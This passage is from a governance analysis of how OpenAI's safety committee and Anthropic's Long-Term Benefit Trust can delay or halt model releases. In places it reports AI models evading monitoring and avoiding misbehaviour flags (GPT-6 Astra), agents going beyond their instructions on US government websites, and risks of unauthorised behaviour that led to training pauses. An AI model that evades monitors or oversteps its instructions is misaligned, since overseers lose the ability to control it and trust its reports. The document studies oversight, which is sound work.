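The evidence that Altman was not candid is fairly strong, but the witnesses are less independent than their number suggests. Much of what Sutskever and the outside directors believed came from Murati. But Toner had first-hand evidence, having learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, who left the board earlier in 2023, also testified that several incidents had made her worry about Altman's candour. One was a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested.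 Both had disclosed their interests and didn't vote, so this is weak evidence of dishonesty. Zilis may also be biased, because she is the mother of four of Musk's children.

OpenAI's lawyers suggested another reason to question the directors' judgement. They asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to the husband of Anthropic's president, and about an article she published in October 2023. Sutskever remembered the article as praising Anthropic and thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had at one point supported removing her from the board.

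Sutskever also recalled a proposal, made the weekend after the dismissal, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other. He was very unhappy about the proposal, but the other directors were more open to it, and Toner seemed the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. This doesn't establish that sympathy for Anthropic affected the vote on Altman. But a director who owns no shares can still prefer a competitor's approach, and employees could reasonably have wondered about that if they had known of the talks.

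WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He worked with them every day, so the outside directors' distance from the company can't explain the mistake. He thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced in board matters.

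### Would better evidence have saved the decision?

A proper inquiry would have strengthened the board's position. An investigator could have interviewed Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo and Lightcap about Altman's earlier career, dropped any claims the evidence didn't support, and given Altman a chance to answer the rest. The directors could then have told employees what he had done. Instead, they had 52 pages of allegations that they hadn't fully checked and were unwilling to publish. Murati, who had supplied much of the material, publicly supported Altman's return.

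However, an inquiry would have carried the risk that worried Sutskever. Each extra interview would have made Altman more likely to find out, and he could have won over directors or employees before the board acted. An outside investigator who reported only to the independent directors might have reduced that risk, but probably couldn't have removed it.

Weak evidence was probably not the main reason for the reversal. Sutskever knew the allegations better than anyone except Murati, and he still changed sides within three days. When a lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, he said no. He testified that he had signed the employees' letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati said at the trial that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Both could want Altman back for that reason without deciding that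 he had been honest.

### Why employees and investors could force a reversal

The directors could dismiss anyone at OpenAI but couldn't stop employees from leaving, and most of the company's value depended on a few hundred people who knew how to build its models. Employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft was ready to hire all of them at once, an option that employees making such threats seldom have. Microsoft also had the money and computers to continue the work, and its 2023 investment had given it greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. If the directors had refused to back down, they might have kept control of a nonprofit with very little left to govern, while Altman continued the work at Microsoft, where they had no authority.

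The share sale must have mattered to some of the employees who signed the letter, but employees who cared about safety also wanted Altman back. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had believed his return was the best way to stop the company from falling apart, according to SarkariForms. She later worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the ones they replaced. In late 2024, OpenAI dissolved her team, which had studied how to prepare for more powerful AI, and she left.

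The board also faced pressure from the company's lawyers. Toner said that an OpenAI lawyer told her she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign immediately, because the dismissal might lead to the company's collapse. She disagreed. Directors in that position need a lawyer who works only for them, since the company's lawyers have good reason to put its survival first.

Better preparation might have made the threat less effective. OpenAI's directors chose an interim chief executive who wanted to bring Altman back, and then had to search for her replacement over a weekend. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, had an experienced new chair ready. OpenAI's directors could have agreed on a successor beforehand and given employees a fuller explanation on the first day. They could also have consulted Microsoft, although it might have warned Altman.

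Even a well-prepared board might have lost, because nearly every employee was willing to leave and Microsoft was willing to hire them. Delaying a single model would probably meet less resistance than firing a popular chief executive, since employees would keep their leader and their jobs. OpenAI's later safety committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, has the narrower power to delay a model. But a long delay shortly before a share sale could still cost employees a lot of money, and a competitor could still offer to hire them.

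## What can OpenAI's safety committee stop, and what has it stopped?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has used its power to delay models. In May 2026, Zico Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for two delays and that nobody had resisted. Details of the delays are not public, nor is the contract that sets out what the committee can stop.

### An advisory panel that included Altman

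OpenAI's board created the safety committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's dismissal and return. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it, and the other directors on it were Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. OpenAI added Paul Nakasone, a retired general, in June. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety practices and could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to advise a board he sat on about how his own company managed risk.

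That September, Altman left the committee and it gained the authority to delay launches, as Fortune's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024) reported. Kolter replaced Taylor as chair. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could delay a model alone. Altman was still on the full board. Company leaders would brief the committee on test results for major models, but it would also hear regularly from the safety and security teams.

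By then, the committee had reviewed one named model, o1. It looked at the test results and the criteria OpenAI had used to decide whether the model was ready. OpenAI also promised that the committee would approve a new framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches". Two years later, shortly before Astra's launch, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still lacked written safeguards for a model rated Critical. If that document needs the committee's approval, the committee could have insisted much earlier that OpenAI fill the gap.

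### What the attorneys general obtained

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI negotiated its 2025 restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They obtained 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain has compared with what is publicly known. The table shows the concessions that matter most for the committee.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What is public |
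|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests | The rule is in the company's charter, but OpenAI hasn't explained which decisions it covers |
| Approval | The committee has a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions | The contract is unpublished |
| Releases | The committee can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release | Kolter's testimony about delays |
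| The chair | Sits only on the Foundation's board and can observe all meetings of the company's board | Kolter holds the post |
| A second separate director | Within a year, at least one more Foundation director stays off the company's board | Christiano, appointed in September 2026, appears to qualify |

Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The more important change may be that OpenAI can no longer easily take those powers away. Its board had created the committee and rewritten its role within four months, and could presumably have rewritten it again. Doing so now would break a commitment to two attorneys general. The agreements also require OpenAI's leaders to meet regularly with the attorneys general's offices, and include a right to hire experts at the nonprofit's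 expense.

However, what the committee can stop depends largely on the meaning of "safety and security". That clearly includes a release that might help someone build a biological weapon. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, or a contract with the military. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract. It has also asked OpenAI for the relevant contract language and for the written consent in which the Foundation's board set out the committee's authority. If managers decide what the phrase means, they can keep a difficult decision away from the committee by treating it as a commercial matter.

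It is also uncertain whether the committee can stop training. The agreements give it oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", but the only power to stop work that they specifically mention is halting a release. If the committee could block a launch but not a training run, it would have no direct way to prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which involved models still in testing.

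Because of the secrecy, it is also unclear whether OpenAI needs the committee's consent before each release or can release a model unless the committee objects in time. The difference matters a lot because the members are part-time and have no known staff of their own, so they could miss the chance to object.

### The five members

The table combines the membership OpenAI announced in 2024 with the Foundation's appointment of Paul Christiano, and assumes that nobody has left.

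| Member | Background | On the company's board? |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chair | Head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | No, but can observe |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general who led Cyber Command | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher and government adviser | No, but can observe |

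This group is much more expert than the seven people who chose dialysis patients in Seattle. Kolter has worked on machine learning since the early 2000s, and Nakasone's experience is relevant to the cybersecurity risks that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical. Seligman is a lawyer, which should help in interpreting an unclear contract. Of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, only D'Angelo kept his seat, so he knows how a guardian body can lose.

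Kolter has also known OpenAI since 2015, when he was close enough to its founders to attend its launch party, according to O'Brien. That is a weak reason to doubt his independence, and Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, called him a good choice. Calvin was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee in November 2025, particularly if it could hire staff. He later helped write Not For Private Gain's much more worried assessment.

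Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will now stay out of all its matters involving OpenAI and all its evaluations of models. His appointment therefore gives the committee an expert but somewhat weakens the government's own testing. The Foundation did not say in its announcement whether he has OpenAI shares from his time as an employee, which matters because his role requires him to be independent of the company's profits.

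Christiano is unlikely to reassure managers out of politeness. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, figures he described as subjective. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly. Someone with these beliefs might be too quick to see danger in an ambiguous test result, but three of the other four committee members also have to answer for the company's performance.

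### Does Christiano fill the second separate seat?

Before Christiano joined, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to add at least one more such director. In July, it appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors whose companies are OpenAI customers, but put them on both boards.

Reports of Christiano's position differ. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation described him as a full member of its own board but only a "non-voting observer" on the company's, and its account is better evidence because it made the appointment. On that basis, he meets the requirement for a second separate director, although the Foundation did not explicitly say that he was filling this seat. Attending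 the company's meetings doesn't disqualify him, since Kolter can attend them too.

His appointment meets the requirement but doesn't change the arrangement much. Three of the committee's five members, and most of the Foundation's directors, still sit on both boards. This overlap shouldn't matter for safety decisions, because the company's directors may consider only the mission when they make them. But the same people also approve the company's plans and hear how much a delay would cost, which is hard to set aside when they judge safety.

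The results of Danish foundations with one or two company insiders on their boards suggest that some overlap between the two boards may be useful. But OpenAI has far more overlap, which weakens the Foundation's ultimate sanction, replacing the company's directors. If the company ignored the committee and the Foundation voted on replacing them, most of the people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves. The Danish savings banks had a similar problem before several of them failed.

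Taylor chairs both boards. When a lawyer asked him at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain cites this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have lost sight of the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. That may be too much to conclude from an answer about research staff, but "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a charity whose committee can halt the company's releases.

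### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025, Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could request delays until OpenAI took particular measures to reduce a risk. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

He was more forthcoming under oath on 12 May 2026, when he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He added that on many other occasions, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed models. According to Not For Private Gain's summary of the transcript, there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

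Kolter's account of the delays is good evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. But he was describing his own committee's work, and his account helped OpenAI defend itself against Musk's claim that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Outsiders also don't know how long the delays lasted or the reasons for them, so they can't tell whether the committee ever held up an important model for long.

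The informal delays may be better evidence of the members' competence. To ask for a missing test before a final review, someone has to notice that it is missing, and the result can change the decision without a confrontation. But a committee might also ask for more data because the briefing was badly written or because the members hadn't understood it. A list of what they asked for and what OpenAI changed as a result would help distinguish these possibilities.

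Kolter also spoke of *requesting* delays both times, but the agreements let the committee *require* them. The difference has no practical effect as long as OpenAI agrees to every request.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The committee's hardest known case was probably Astra, OpenAI's first model rated Critical. CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, stated that the committee had the final say over new releases, including Astra. If so, it must at least have allowed Astra's launch on 3 September.

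But no public source shows how the members reached that decision, or whether they took a formal vote. OpenAI's two September announcements describe restrictions on Astra's strongest cybersecurity features and extra monitoring of the model's behavior, but they don't mention the committee or identify who proposed these measures. The committee may have demanded some of them, or it may have accepted a package that OpenAI's staff had already put together. CNMO科技 also reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position.

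The decision came before Christiano's appointment, so Kolter was probably the only machine learning researcher on the committee at the time. The evidence was unusually hard to weigh because Astra behaved better than its predecessor in tests but was also harder to monitor. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, which is less reassuring if Astra is better at avoiding flags. Members could reasonably have approved the release anyway, because Astra evaded monitoring mainly when instructed to. No one has published their reasons, so outsiders can't judge how well they dealt with this problem.

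### Who decided to pause training?

OpenAI also paused some of its own training in July and September 2026, and no public evidence connects the committee with either decision.

Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the first pause came in July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The pause lasted two weeks, but many tasks involving Astra stayed on hold until they met OpenAI's new security requirements. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. It described all of these steps as its own decisions. Not For Private Gain reports that the committee was to oversee the investigation into the incident, but could not find out whether the committee had any part in the events that led to it.

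Under the rules OpenAI introduced in August, employees make the urgent decisions. Automated monitors must alert the company's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training or test (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Five part-time directors could not do this job. They could decide whether it was safe to restart after a long pause, because that decision can wait for several days of review. OpenAI hasn't said whether it consulted them before restarting in August.

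In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon quoted a company statement that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont describes the release as delayed, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't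 Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) describes the model as shelved. Beaumont attributes the decision to the company and doesn't mention the committee.

The committee keeps its proceedings confidential, so it may have been involved in any of these decisions. Managers may also have acted because they expected it to object. But they had other reasons to be cautious that autumn. OpenAI had just had several embarrassing incidents, Altman had publicly called for the industry to slow down, and White House officials were about to meet AI executives. A company is more likely to fight its safety committee when it has fewer such reasons for caution.

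### Would OpenAI accept a costly refusal?

Kolter's testimony fits two explanations. OpenAI's managers may have accepted the delays because they knew the committee could insist, in which case the lack of conflict reflects real authority. Or they may have gone along because the delays were short and caused little disruption, or because they agreed with them. In that case, nobody knows what would happen if the committee refused something the managers badly wanted.

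Some made-up numbers show how little the two formal delays can settle. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the committee's authority is real or that it depends on managers' goodwill. Managers would accept a cheap delay 95% of the time if the authority is real and 80% of the time if it isn't. The chance of their accepting two in a row is then 90% in the first case and 64% in the second, assuming the decisions are independent. The observer should become only slightly more confident that the authority is real:

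0.90 / (0.90 + 0.64) ≈ 58%

Now suppose the committee ordered a halt to a very profitable model, and managers would obey 80% of the time if its authority is real but only 20% of the time if it isn't. If they obeyed, the observer's confidence that the authority is real would rise from 50% to 80%. One expensive refusal would therefore be much more informative than several cheap ones, though the committee shouldn't block a safe model just to prove that it can.

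The two formal delays may have been more expensive than this example assumes. OpenAI could clear that up by publishing how long they lasted and why they happened after the models came out, when commercial secrecy matters less. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include this information in its first annual mission report, which the restructuring agreements require. Christiano also wants the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard his own committee does not yet meet.

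On balance, the evidence suggests that the committee has some real influence over timing, but there is very little evidence on whether OpenAI would obey a refusal. The legal basis for a refusal is stronger than it was in 2024, and employees would have less reason to revolt than they did when the board dismissed Altman. But refusing could have much more serious consequences if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain calls for the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after the sale.

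A dispute over monitoring could test the committee. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the committee and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the most advanced models were becoming harder to monitor. They argued that as long as OpenAI and its competitors relied on monitoring for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that made it harder. Following that advice could mean rejecting a method that made a model smarter and cheaper to run. If a competitor had already adopted the method, the committee would have to hold back OpenAI's best product while customers bought the competitor's.

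## What can Anthropic's trust do about a release it opposes?

Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no general power to halt a release. Its trustees elect four of the company's seven directors. The board oversees the managers, who decide which models to release. Trustees who opposed a release could advise against it or ask the directors they had elected to intervene. If that failed, they could replace those directors.

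### What the rules say about a release

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but cannot vote on other matters that go to stockholders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing also explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. A decision about one model probably counts as day-to-day management or strategy.

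Anthropic also explained in the filing how it handles a release. Sharma (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that employees on the Frontier Red Team first analyse whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

The board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, so the trustees can't rely on the policy for notice or consultation before a launch. Outside review can also come late. In late October, the external evaluator METR published its review of Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk as of July.

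The exception is that the board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the "marginal risk" argument about other companies' models. This could happen often, because several companies have models of similar ability. But if managers decide what counts as relying "heavily" on the argument, they also decide when the trustees get a veto. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, called the approvals "substantive safeguards" but asked who makes sure managers get them before going ahead.

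### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's initial public offering closed on 20 November. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The structure in the filing, which separates the right to profits from the right to vote, should therefore now be in force.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but no more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
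| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The co-founders' Class F share lets them elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose, and outvote the public on most other questions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained that issuing more stock can't dilute this control, and that the founders would keep it even if they gave away 98% of their other shares. If most of them can't agree how to vote, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears after 90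 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company.

The founders and the trust therefore control different things, and investors who bought shares in November control very little. This protects the trustees from investors who want a faster launch, but much less from the founders, two of whom run the company.

Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's stake, the trust's share has no economic value, so a costly delay wouldn't leave the trustees with less money to give away. Anthropic has put about 847 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a charitable Public Benefit Fund, which Kahn reported is separate from the trust.

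### The seat that decides the majority

With a majority of four out of seven, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against a release to block it if the three directors elected by the founders supported it. Suppose each of the four had an 80% chance of voting against it. If they decided independently, the chance of all four doing so would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Directors who discussed the evidence together would probably agree more often than that.

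The trust also doesn't fully control one of its four board seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, when the trustees choose this "designated" director, or try to remove the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

This check applies to the seat that turns three directors into a majority. A trustee who thought the designated director was too relaxed about risk could allege only a difference of judgement, not misconduct, so the employees could end up deciding. OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly backed their chief executive against the board in 2023. Anthropic's employees might side with the trustees if they too were worried about the model, but many would presumably own shares that could lose value in a long delay.

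Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, would normally require that committee to be independent. But Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. So the trust's power over the board allowed a senior manager to join the committee that can challenge the trust's choice.

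The trust's appointees have also lost their majority on the board. Anthropic announced that they had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026, but another appointee, the software executive Jay Kreps, left on 22 May. His seat was still empty in late October, leaving three directors appointed by the trust (Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell) and three others (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi).

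*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that, under the charter in force shortly before the IPO, the chief executive could break a tied board vote. If the board had split evenly over a release that autumn, Dario Amodei could have settled the dispute about his own decision. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the vacant board seat, and there is no public explanation for why they took at least five months to do so.

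### How the trust can change or end

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it called the arrangement experimental and included "failsafe" provisions. A large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow as the trust gained power. These provisions gave the company a way to correct a badly designed trust, but they might also let the people the trust was supposed to restrain weaken it.

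Accounts differ on the current threshold for overruling the trust, which some put at 85% of shareholders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer on AI, instead concluded that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. Under the new share structure, the effect of an 85% threshold would depend on whether the founders' 50.1% of the votes counted towards it. If it did, nobody could reach 85% without the founders, who would themselves need about 70% of the remaining votes. If only the other shares counted, the founders would have far less influence over the result.

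The charter used before the IPO gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock, according to loops. Any weak point is therefore likely to be in the separate agreement that governs the trust.

That agreement was secret for years. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque and said it could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic filed the agreement publicly four days later. Investors can now check the terms, but very few can sue over a breach.

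An investor or group can enforce the agreement only if it holds at least 10% of the voting shares, not counting the trust's and founders' special shares. Sharma reported that it must have held that stake for a year and must keep it throughout the lawsuit. The stake would probably be worth tens of billions of dollars at the offering price, and nobody who first bought shares in the IPO could qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement. If managers ignored the trust, the trustees would probably have to bring the case themselves.

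Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once their Class F share ends, according to KSL, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This makes it harder for outsiders to take over the board quickly. If someone uncommitted to the mission obtained the trust's special share, the directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public purpose.

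### From alignment research to economics and physics

The first five trustees, in 2023, included one prominent AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, and had long worked on the risks of new technologies. Neil "Buddy" Shah and Kanika Bahl ran global health and development charities, and Zach Robinson led an organisation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Only Shah remains, and the table shows who served with him in late October 2026, when one of the five seats was empty.

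| Trustee | Background |
|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of a national security think tank; former adviser to Senator John McCain |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist; chair of the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist; member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government |

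In its filing, Anthropic described the trust as a body of people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees built a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz argued that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems a fair description of its members, although even the first group was mostly people who had run organisations.

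The newer trustees suit some parts of the job. Bernanke won a Nobel prize for work that included the role of banks in financial crises, and he led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 crash. He therefore knows a lot about institutions that look profitable until they suddenly fail, a problem that the directors of several Danish savings banks failed to deal with. But when Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment, Daniela Amodei emphasised his ability to help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies.

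Stubbs comes closest to being a technical reviewer. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and was the first project scientist for a large observatory in Chile. Kahn reports that he uses AI tools in his research every day and has written about the difficulty of reproducing results when a model gives different answers to the same question. This experience should help him notice when a safety test is too unreliable to support a conclusion, but he may not know how a model might hide its abilities from testers.

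The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so managers can't formally refuse to reappoint someone who opposes them. But trustees who lack knowledge in some area can also keep choosing successors who lack it too. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

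### The directors and their safety committee

Most of the technical judgement has to come from the directors. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of its models. In October, KSL identified the committee's members as Narasimhan and Liddell.

The trust appointed both directors, and neither works for Anthropic. Narasimhan is the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. He has spent years deciding whether the evidence on a product was good enough to submit to a regulator. That may be the closest experience to a release decision that anyone on the board has outside AI. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and then General Motors, and later worked in the Trump White House. He should understand the commercial pressures on managers and know how to question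 their forecasts.

But neither of them is an AI researcher, and Narasimhan also runs a very large company. Two of the five members of OpenAI's committee have done machine learning research, and the committee can require a halt. Anthropic's committee "helps oversee" safety, which is a much vaguer role. The full board could act on its advice only if a majority agreed.

The directors may also have a financial stake that the trustees lack. Dario and Daniela Amodei each own about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price. Razavi is a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, and preferred shareholders elected her before the IPO. Listed American companies usually pay their outside directors partly in shares, and if Anthropic does this, the directors chosen by the trustees will also have a stake in its releases.

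A director can own shares and still count as "independent" under Nasdaq's rules, which mainly require that the director have no employment or business tie that could interfere with their judgement. Anthropic's lead independent director is Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. A modest grant of shares would matter little to someone that rich, but it could matter more to a future director who came from a university or a safety organisation. Anthropic could avoid this problem by paying the trust's directors a fixed cash fee.

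### The trustees' record

The trust has mainly used its power by appointing directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees would first elect one of five directors and eventually three. The board later grew to seven, and the trustees chose Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. The trustees are not publicly known to have removed a director or refused to approve a Risk Report.

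The trustees have also been slow to fill their own seats. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved to an executive post in August, which left only three trustees. Stubbs joined in October, but Cuéllar's seat was still empty at the end of that month, as Anthropic prepared for its IPO.

The best-known example of the trust influencing a release is Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. The Financial Times reported that the trustees had encouraged a limited release. If so, they knew about the model early enough to give advice, which the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't guarantee.

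It is hard to tell how much the trustees' advice mattered. Managers had good reasons of their own to restrict a model that could help criminals break into computer systems, and may already have decided to do so. The trustees might have changed the plan, or strengthened the position of managers who already favoured caution. Zico Kolter's sworn testimony that OpenAI's committee formally requested two delays is better evidence of influence, although he didn't explain what would have happened without the requests. There is no sign in either case that outsiders stopped managers who wanted to go ahead.

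### Can indirect power work in time?

Anthropic expected the trustees to improve its leaders' incentives, especially on catastrophic risks, by choosing the directors those leaders answer to. A chief executive who knows the board might replace him has a reason to be careful well before any particular model is ready.

The Danish foundations also govern by electing directors, and their long record offers some support for this approach. If the trustees chose directors who understood the risks and were willing to disagree with management, they might never need to intervene themselves. Outsiders would see almost none of this influence, so the lack of public conflict at Anthropic is weak evidence that the trust has failed.

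Critics doubt that the trust could affect an urgent decision. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on a dangerous release. The directors of a Delaware company have general legal authority over its managers, so Anthropic's board could order a delay without such a rule. But managers don't ordinarily have to ask the board first, so customers may already be using the model by the time the directors hear about the decision.

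Replacing directors would take longer. The trustees would have to agree that the board had failed, find people willing to serve, and perhaps win an employee vote on the designated seat. The new directors would then need time to understand the evidence. Anthropic's trustees left one board seat empty for at least five months, far longer than OpenAI took to launch Astra after its first warning. They could act faster if they kept a list of qualified candidates who had already agreed to serve.

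Even then, the new board might have to overrule or dismiss a chief executive who co-founded the company. He and the other founders would still control the remaining three seats and most shareholder votes. They could also leave, and many employees might follow them, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. A threat to replace the directors will influence managers only if they believe the trustees would accept that risk.

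A right to advance notice would help the trustees without giving them a general veto. Anthropic could send them the safety evidence when the chief executive receives it, and agree to delay the release for a fixed number of days if a majority of them objected, so that they could take their objections to the board. Sharma proposed similar rules for AI companies in general. Each company would specify who can impose a pause and who can override it, and anyone who overrode a pause would have to record the reasons before the release.

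Sharma also suggested that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay in advance, including computing bills, promises to customers and employees' pay. Anthropic looks able to afford one. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the IPO and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Losing a whole quarter's revenue would use up about 13% of that cash, and holding back one new model would cost much less, because customers could keep paying for the old ones. However, Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so its managers would find repeated delays much harder to accept.

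## How much technical knowledge does the judgement take?

Anthropic's trustees and safety committee include no career AI safety researcher. How much that matters depends on how much of a release decision is technical. The decision involves at least five questions, and specialists are clearly the best judges of only two: what the model can do and whether the safeguards will hold. In the table, "generalist" means a capable person with no training in AI or in the field where the danger lies.

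| Question | Who can answer it best | What a generalist can check |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Specialists in the relevant danger, such as cybersecurity or biology | Whether testers used the strongest version, and what they left untested |
| Will the safeguards hold? | Specialists in attacking and monitoring AI models | Whether the company chose a passing score before seeing the results |
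| How likely is serious harm? | Several kinds of expert together | Whether the estimate follows from its assumptions |
| What would a delay cost? | Finance staff, customers, and people the model could help or harm | Whether the company counts public costs separately from its own |
| Who may impose the remaining risk on others? | Nobody has special expertise | The whole argument |

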